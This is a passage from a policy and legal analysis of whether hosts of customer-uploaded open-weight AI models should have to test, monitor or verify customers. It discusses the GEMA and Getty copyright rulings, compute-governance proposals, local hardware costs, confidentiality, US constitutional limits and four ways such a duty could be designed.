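In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich held that a language model's weights can contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court inferred that the model had memorized them. It held that lyrics stored only as numbers spread across the weights can still be copies, even if people need a machine to perceive them. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI, because the exception allows copying for analysis and the model had retained the works themselves. OpenAI appealed, so the judgment was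 not final.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had imported an infringing article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file in cloud storage could be an article, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, which these weights never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

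The rulings conflict less than they seem. GEMA proved that the model could reproduce particular works, while Getty's argument didn't depend on the weights storing its pictures. An English court that heard evidence like GEMA's might also find that the model contained a copy. The Munich court didn't hold that every model contains all its training data.

The question is relevant to the small firm's host. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, had memorized large parts of the first Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning or removing refusals would probably not erase the memorized text. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a host in Germany might be storing a copy of the novel with every large Llama derivative its customers upload.

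A host would not automatically owe damages if a customer's model reproduced passages from a copyrighted book. The customer chose to upload the weights, and the EU safe harbor protects the host until it knows of the infringement. If the publisher sent a notice identifying the model and the passages it reproduced, the host would have to disable that model quickly or risk losing its protection. A notice that named only the Llama family would be less effective, since a host needs to know about a specific infringement, and some derivatives might no longer reproduce the book. Courts can also order a host to stop an infringement even when it owes no damages.

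The Munich ruling is more favorable to hosts on liability for model outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible for the recited lyrics, rather than the users who had asked for them, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. A host of customer-supplied weights does neither, so on that reasoning the proper defendant would be the developer or the customer, at least until the host learned of the infringement and kept hosting the model.

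In the UK, a business that possesses an infringing copy is liable only if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. After *Getty*, a UK host can reasonably assume that ordinary weights are not infringing copies. That assumption would be less reasonable if a publisher sent the host pages of a novel that a customer's model had reproduced. The host couldn't then avoid liability by arguing that weights aren't physical objects, because the court ruled that a cloud file can be an "article".

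## Arguments for and against a duty to check

Existing law mostly lets hosts wait until somebody reports a harmful model or customer. A duty to check would require hosts to look for danger before anyone reports it, by testing uploaded weights, verifying customers' identities or monitoring what customers do.

### The case for a duty

Regulators can't watch everyone who runs an open-weight model, but they could watch the companies that rent out the machines, because only a few of those companies are large. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), AWS, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market. A 2023 post on the technology blog Interconnected compared the handful of clouds that matter for AI with the more than 4,000 banks in the United States, which already check their customers. But the business of running models is less concentrated than these figures suggest, because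 a 70-billion-parameter model can run on four chips, which many small platforms can supply.

Hosts can also see or stop much of what customers do. On a managed service, the host's software handles the weights and every prompt. Ansari reports that Google logs prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models on its Vertex AI platform, regardless of the developer's retention policy. A company that rents out bare machines may see nothing inside them, but it can still switch them off.

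Hosts also profit from the use. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, renting out four chips for a year would bring in about $88,000 from either the small security firm or an extortion gang. If the host bears none of the harm to outsiders, it will charge too little and accept too many risky customers. But the electricity company also profits from those chips, and nobody expects it to inspect models. The host's profit supports making it pay for checks more than it supports expecting those checks to work.

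Finally, the host may be the only party besides the customer that can stop a modified open-weight model while it is running. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a documentation template for such models, assumes that no central party controls access or monitors use, and that documentation gets lost as people modify and republish the files. Meta can't switch off the firm's Llama derivative, and whoever removed its refusals may be anonymous. Potential victims can protect themselves against some harms, for example by keeping backups, but backups don't help someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic image.

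The case for checking is strongest for managed services. A host that only rents out machines may be unable to see what it is supposed to check, and a duty on hosts would not cover a criminal group that uses its own hardware.

### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for using cloud companies to enforce AI rules. It gives compute providers the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The proposal is aimed at the few customers who train or deploy the most advanced models, and it excludes services that offer ready-made models. Ansari thinks the idea transfers well from training models to running them, but that nobody has worked out how. A training customer is typically a large company with a long job, while a model in use may receive millions of short requests, many from other programs.

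A cloud provider acting as a securer protects models and data from theft. This matters greatly for a secret frontier model but hardly at all for weights that anyone can download. A provider that hosts derivatives of open-weight models would do more good by protecting customers' accounts, since criminals who hijack an account can run models at the victim's expense.

Of the duties proposed for cloud providers, record keeping applies best to hosts of customer-supplied weights. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep basic information about customers and their use of the machines so that investigators can trace an incident. Suppose the police found a gang's model on a seized laptop. If hosts had recorded a hash of every upload and the account it came from, the police could ask them which account had run that exact file, and no host would have needed to store prompts.

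Usage figures give a provider a rough idea of how capable a newly trained model is, but not of how dangerous a model already in use is. A provider can often tell training from use without seeing the customer's code or data, because a model in use needs constant internet traffic, while training usually reads data stored nearby. But Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't verify the details of a workload without seeing that code or data. Even simple classification produces errors. Classifiers trained on one set of recorded workloads told ten AI architectures apart with 95% accuracy, and at that rate they would misclassify 500 of 10,000 jobs.

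Providers can easily enforce their rules by closing an account. A managed host can also refuse to load a particular model, because it loads the weights itself. Heim and colleagues judged it impossible to block one particular model without seeing customers' code or data, which is right for rented machines. A managed host could also take a milder step, such as limiting a customer's computing power while it investigates.

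### How far misuse could move

A duty on hosts would achieve little if criminals could easily run the same models elsewhere. The table shows what some open-weight models needed to run in spring 2026. The first two rows come from *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), whose prices date from late March 2026. The other rows come from *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026).

| Model | Memory needed | A machine that can run it | Price |
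|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters** | About 6 GB | MacBook Pro laptop | £2,199 |
| **DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative** | About 40 GB | NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop | £4,200 |
| **MiniMax M2.5** | Under 256 GB | One Mac Studio | About A$11,000 |
| **Kimi-K2.5, heavily compressed** | 480 GB | Two Mac Studios | A$22,000 |

The DeepSeek model is the same size as the small firm's. The 40-gigabyte figure must refer to a compressed copy, since the full model takes 140 gigabytes. A gang that can extort millions of dollars can afford a £4,200 desktop. Newer open-weight models may need more memory.

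The compressed Kimi-K2.5 wrote only 17 tokens a second on a single NVIDIA GH200, a data-center chip, which limits what the gang could do with the model. At that rate, a 1,000-token ransom note would take a minute, but 50,000 phishing emails of 300 tokens each would take ten days. An operation that ran hundreds of AI agents at once would need far more hardware, so it would be much more likely to need a host. Checks by hosts could therefore hinder large automated attacks, but they would do almost nothing to prevent a single ransom note.

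Running a model at home saves money in some cases but not others. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum for people who run their own models, quotes one member who spent $20 on electricity to process 8 billion tokens, which would have cost $400 through the cheapest online service. Another member calculated that a new computer would have to run at its limit for six years to beat the price of OpenAI's models. Home users usually give up some capability too. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) puts open models six months to a year behind leading closed ones.

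Some criminals prefer hosted models enough to pay $60 a month for stolen access to them. Others have already moved away from them, such as the China-linked group that ran open-weight models on compromised machines to avoid monitoring.

Home users still have to get the files from somewhere. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that local use reduces dependence on the big clouds but makes Hugging Face nearly an "obligatory passage point" for finding and loading models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that the US government ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large clouds. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because people can copy model files for free, so a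 ban would work much better on future models than on those already on thousands of disks.

MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, it will push malicious customers toward less strict ones. They suggest a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to members that supervise their providers. Such a club could lose its leverage if other countries learned to make comparable chips. Decentralized services, which spread a model across many volunteers' computers, would be even harder to regulate because there may be no company to hold responsible. They tend to be slow, though.

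### Costs, secrets and legitimate users

Checks also cost small platforms proportionally more. If compliance staff cost every host $200,000 a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a platform earning $2 million and 0.01% at one earning $2 billion. Interconnected supported customer checks but predicted that they would strengthen the biggest clouds, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. An industry open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights promote competition among clouds as well as model developers. A costly duty could undermine that competition. If small platforms were exempt, criminals would know to use them. Shared tools would be better, and Heim and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could help provide them. With a common list of file hashes and a standard refusal test, each platform would pay mainly for staff to investigate the results.

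Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a company's fine-tuned weights may be its most valuable trade secret. *How to Regulate the Cloud* points out that the parent companies of the largest clouds also compete with and invest in their customers. A startup might reasonably worry about letting Amazon, which sells its own Nova models, test the startup's model for dangerous abilities.

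One reply is that checks could limit what people see. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests an automated system for managed services that keeps and inspects logs only when a precise classifier detects a particular kind of misuse. Similar checks on rented machines might require advances in confidential computing, according to the paper. A test of uploaded weights could likewise produce a score without showing employees the model. This would protect the startup from curious staff, but the startup would still have to trust the company that ran the test.

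Models that rarely refuse also have legitimate users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists vulnerability research and incident response among the benefits of open weights, and Hugging Face's defenders needed an open-weight model when commercial ones blocked their work. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) mentions authorized security testing and the analysis of sensitive data. Other users dislike being refused, such as a member of the forum in *Open AI in the Wild* who compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut".

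These are good reasons not to ban such models, but weaker arguments against a duty to check. A host could test the small firm's model, ask what it was for and then run it. The firm would lose some time and privacy but keep its model. But a host facing penalties for mistakes might find it cheaper to reject the firm than to investigate it, so the penalties would matter as much as the checks.

A duty would also give private companies more power to decide what is dangerous. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that this is difficult because a model can contain illegal content, like a file, and also be an open-ended tool. A host might reject a model for discussing drugs or sex when no law forbids it. However, hosts already make such decisions under terms that give them sole discretion, often without publishing their reasons. A duty without safeguards could make arbitrary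 decisions more common, but a statute could define the danger more narrowly and give customers a right to appeal. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) recommends public consultation, judicial review and limits on what regulators can request.

### What the US Constitution might allow

Some of these checks might be unconstitutional in the United States. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, examines rules that would make cloud companies report on customers who train large models. Much of its reasoning also applies to companies that run customers' models.

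The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government or by a company acting as its agent, but it doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. Several appeals courts have held that requiring companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about doesn't make them government agents, because no law compels them to search for it. Lu concludes that a rule limited to violations a provider already knows about would probably be safe under the Fourth Amendment, while a rule forcing providers to inspect data they don't currently inspect might not be.

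The next question is whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the telephone company. By analogy, Lu expects that the government could require records of how much computing a customer bought. The contents of encrypted files are different, since the customer has taken steps to hide them. Courts disagree about whether customers give up their expectation of privacy by accepting a company's terms. One court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to scans of stored files, while another held that an email provider's right of access didn't end its customers' expectation of privacy.

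Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. A host that relied entirely on classifiers might therefore hand the police evidence that a court would exclude.

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech, which can include laws requiring companies to disclose information. Courts readily accept requirements to report plain facts, such as a customer's name or chip-hours. Lu expects courts to be stricter if a provider has to judge whether a model could be used maliciously. On that reasoning, a duty to report test results, such as harmful answers to 900 of 1,000 prompts, would be easier to defend than a duty to report "dangerous" models.

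Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would be compelled speech. This argument is less certain, because courts often distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. The best-known dispute, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended without a ruling when the FBI found another way into the phone. A managed host wouldn't need such software, because it already decrypts the weights to run them. A law requiring the host to test the weights could still raise the question of whether it was searching on the government's behalf.

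### Banks, telephone companies and airlines

Supporters of customer checks often compare cloud providers to banks, which must by law identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Issues argues that these requirements don't amount to surveillance of customers' finances. Many customers might disagree, but the comparison works well for account information. A host knows who pays and how much computing they use, much as a bank knows who sends money and how much.

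The comparison with financial reporting works less well for prompts. A payment record shows an amount and two parties, while a prompt may contain a medical history or a draft contract. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Telephone companies keep records of calls, but nobody expects them to listen for crimes. A 1994 US law requires them to be able to carry out a wiretap when a court orders one, which is a much narrower duty than monitoring everyone.

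The telephone comparison has its own weaknesses. A telephone company carries words that its customers speak, whereas the host's machines produce the ransomware. Telephone companies have traditionally had to serve everyone on equal terms, while hosts can choose their customers.

Neither comparison covers uploaded weights. Airport baggage checks are closer, because a host could also test weights once, before running them. Heim and colleagues mention airlines among the private companies that already help enforce safety rules, by verifying passengers' identities and refusing to let some board. People accept brief searches before a flight partly because a bomb has no legitimate use on board. But a model with its refusals removed has legitimate uses, so a test result could more easily justify asking the customer about the model than refusing to host it.

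Banking also shows how long such a scheme can take to build. According to Ansari, international rules against money laundering developed over about thirty years and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. They have survived attempts to move money out of reach only because countries cooperate. An equivalent system for hosts would face the same problem, since customers could try to move model weights out of reach, and files are easier to move than money.

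### Four ways to design a duty

A legislature could combine several designs. The table compares how each would affect an extortion gang that runs an altered Llama 3.3 on a managed endpoint.

| Design | Proponent or closest model | Effect on the gang |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties after notice** | EU hosting rules and US copyright law | None until someone identifies the host |
| **Duties that rise with involvement** | Partnership on AI; dri.es | The host would have to monitor use, and perhaps test the model |
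| **Duties above a threshold** | Heim, Anderljung and Belfield for usage; MacCarthy for capability | Probably none, because the model and its use are too small |
| **Legal protection in return for checks** | US copyright safe harbor | Depends on which checks the law lists |

Duties that begin after notice protect privacy best and fit Lu's analysis, because the host acts only on what it has learned. They also suit public sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, whose moderation of uploaded models Gorwa and Veale studied. They do little about private endpoints, because victims seldom know which host, if any, to notify.

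dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* observes that open weights divide control among whoever releases a model, distributes it, fine-tunes it and builds it into a product. If responsibility followed that division, a managed host would have more duties than a company renting out machines. The rule is fair in that it asks nobody to check what they can't see, but it rewards hosts for seeing less. A platform could escape its duties by encrypting everything or letting customers install their own software.

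Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that thresholds based on training compute let regulators focus on a few large companies. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would exclude small-scale computing from their rules for this reason, and also to protect privacy. They acknowledge that a dangerous specialized model could fall well below a threshold, because AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model that outperformed people, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They think checks in advance make most sense for harms, such as a catastrophic attack, that are too large for anyone to compensate the victims, and that penalties afterwards are usually enough for the rest. By that standard, the courts should handle the hospital's $5 million loss.

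A capability threshold would measure the danger more directly. Anthropic argues that testing should determine whether an open model is too risky, and that the testing would need to be global. Hosts wouldn't have to repeat all the tests if an evaluator tested each new base model once. They could use weight fingerprints to find descendants of the base models above the threshold and check only those more closely. This would miss some dangerous models, because fine-tuning can add dangerous knowledge to a model whose base was below the threshold.

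Under the fourth design, a host that carried out a set list of checks could not be sued for negligence over a customer's misuse. The list might include verifying business customers, hashing every upload, running a refusal test and investigating serious alerts within two days. Hosts would then no longer fear that looking for misuse makes them liable. Aviation safety rules offer partial support, since Ansari concludes from them that companies report incidents more readily when the reports can't be used against them.

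The protection would be worth little where hosts already face a low risk of losing in court, as they probably do in the United States after *Taamneh*. A fixed list could also go out of date while still protecting everyone who followed it. The protection might not avoid the constitutional problem either, because a court could decide that a law that rewards searching heavily enough in effect requires it.
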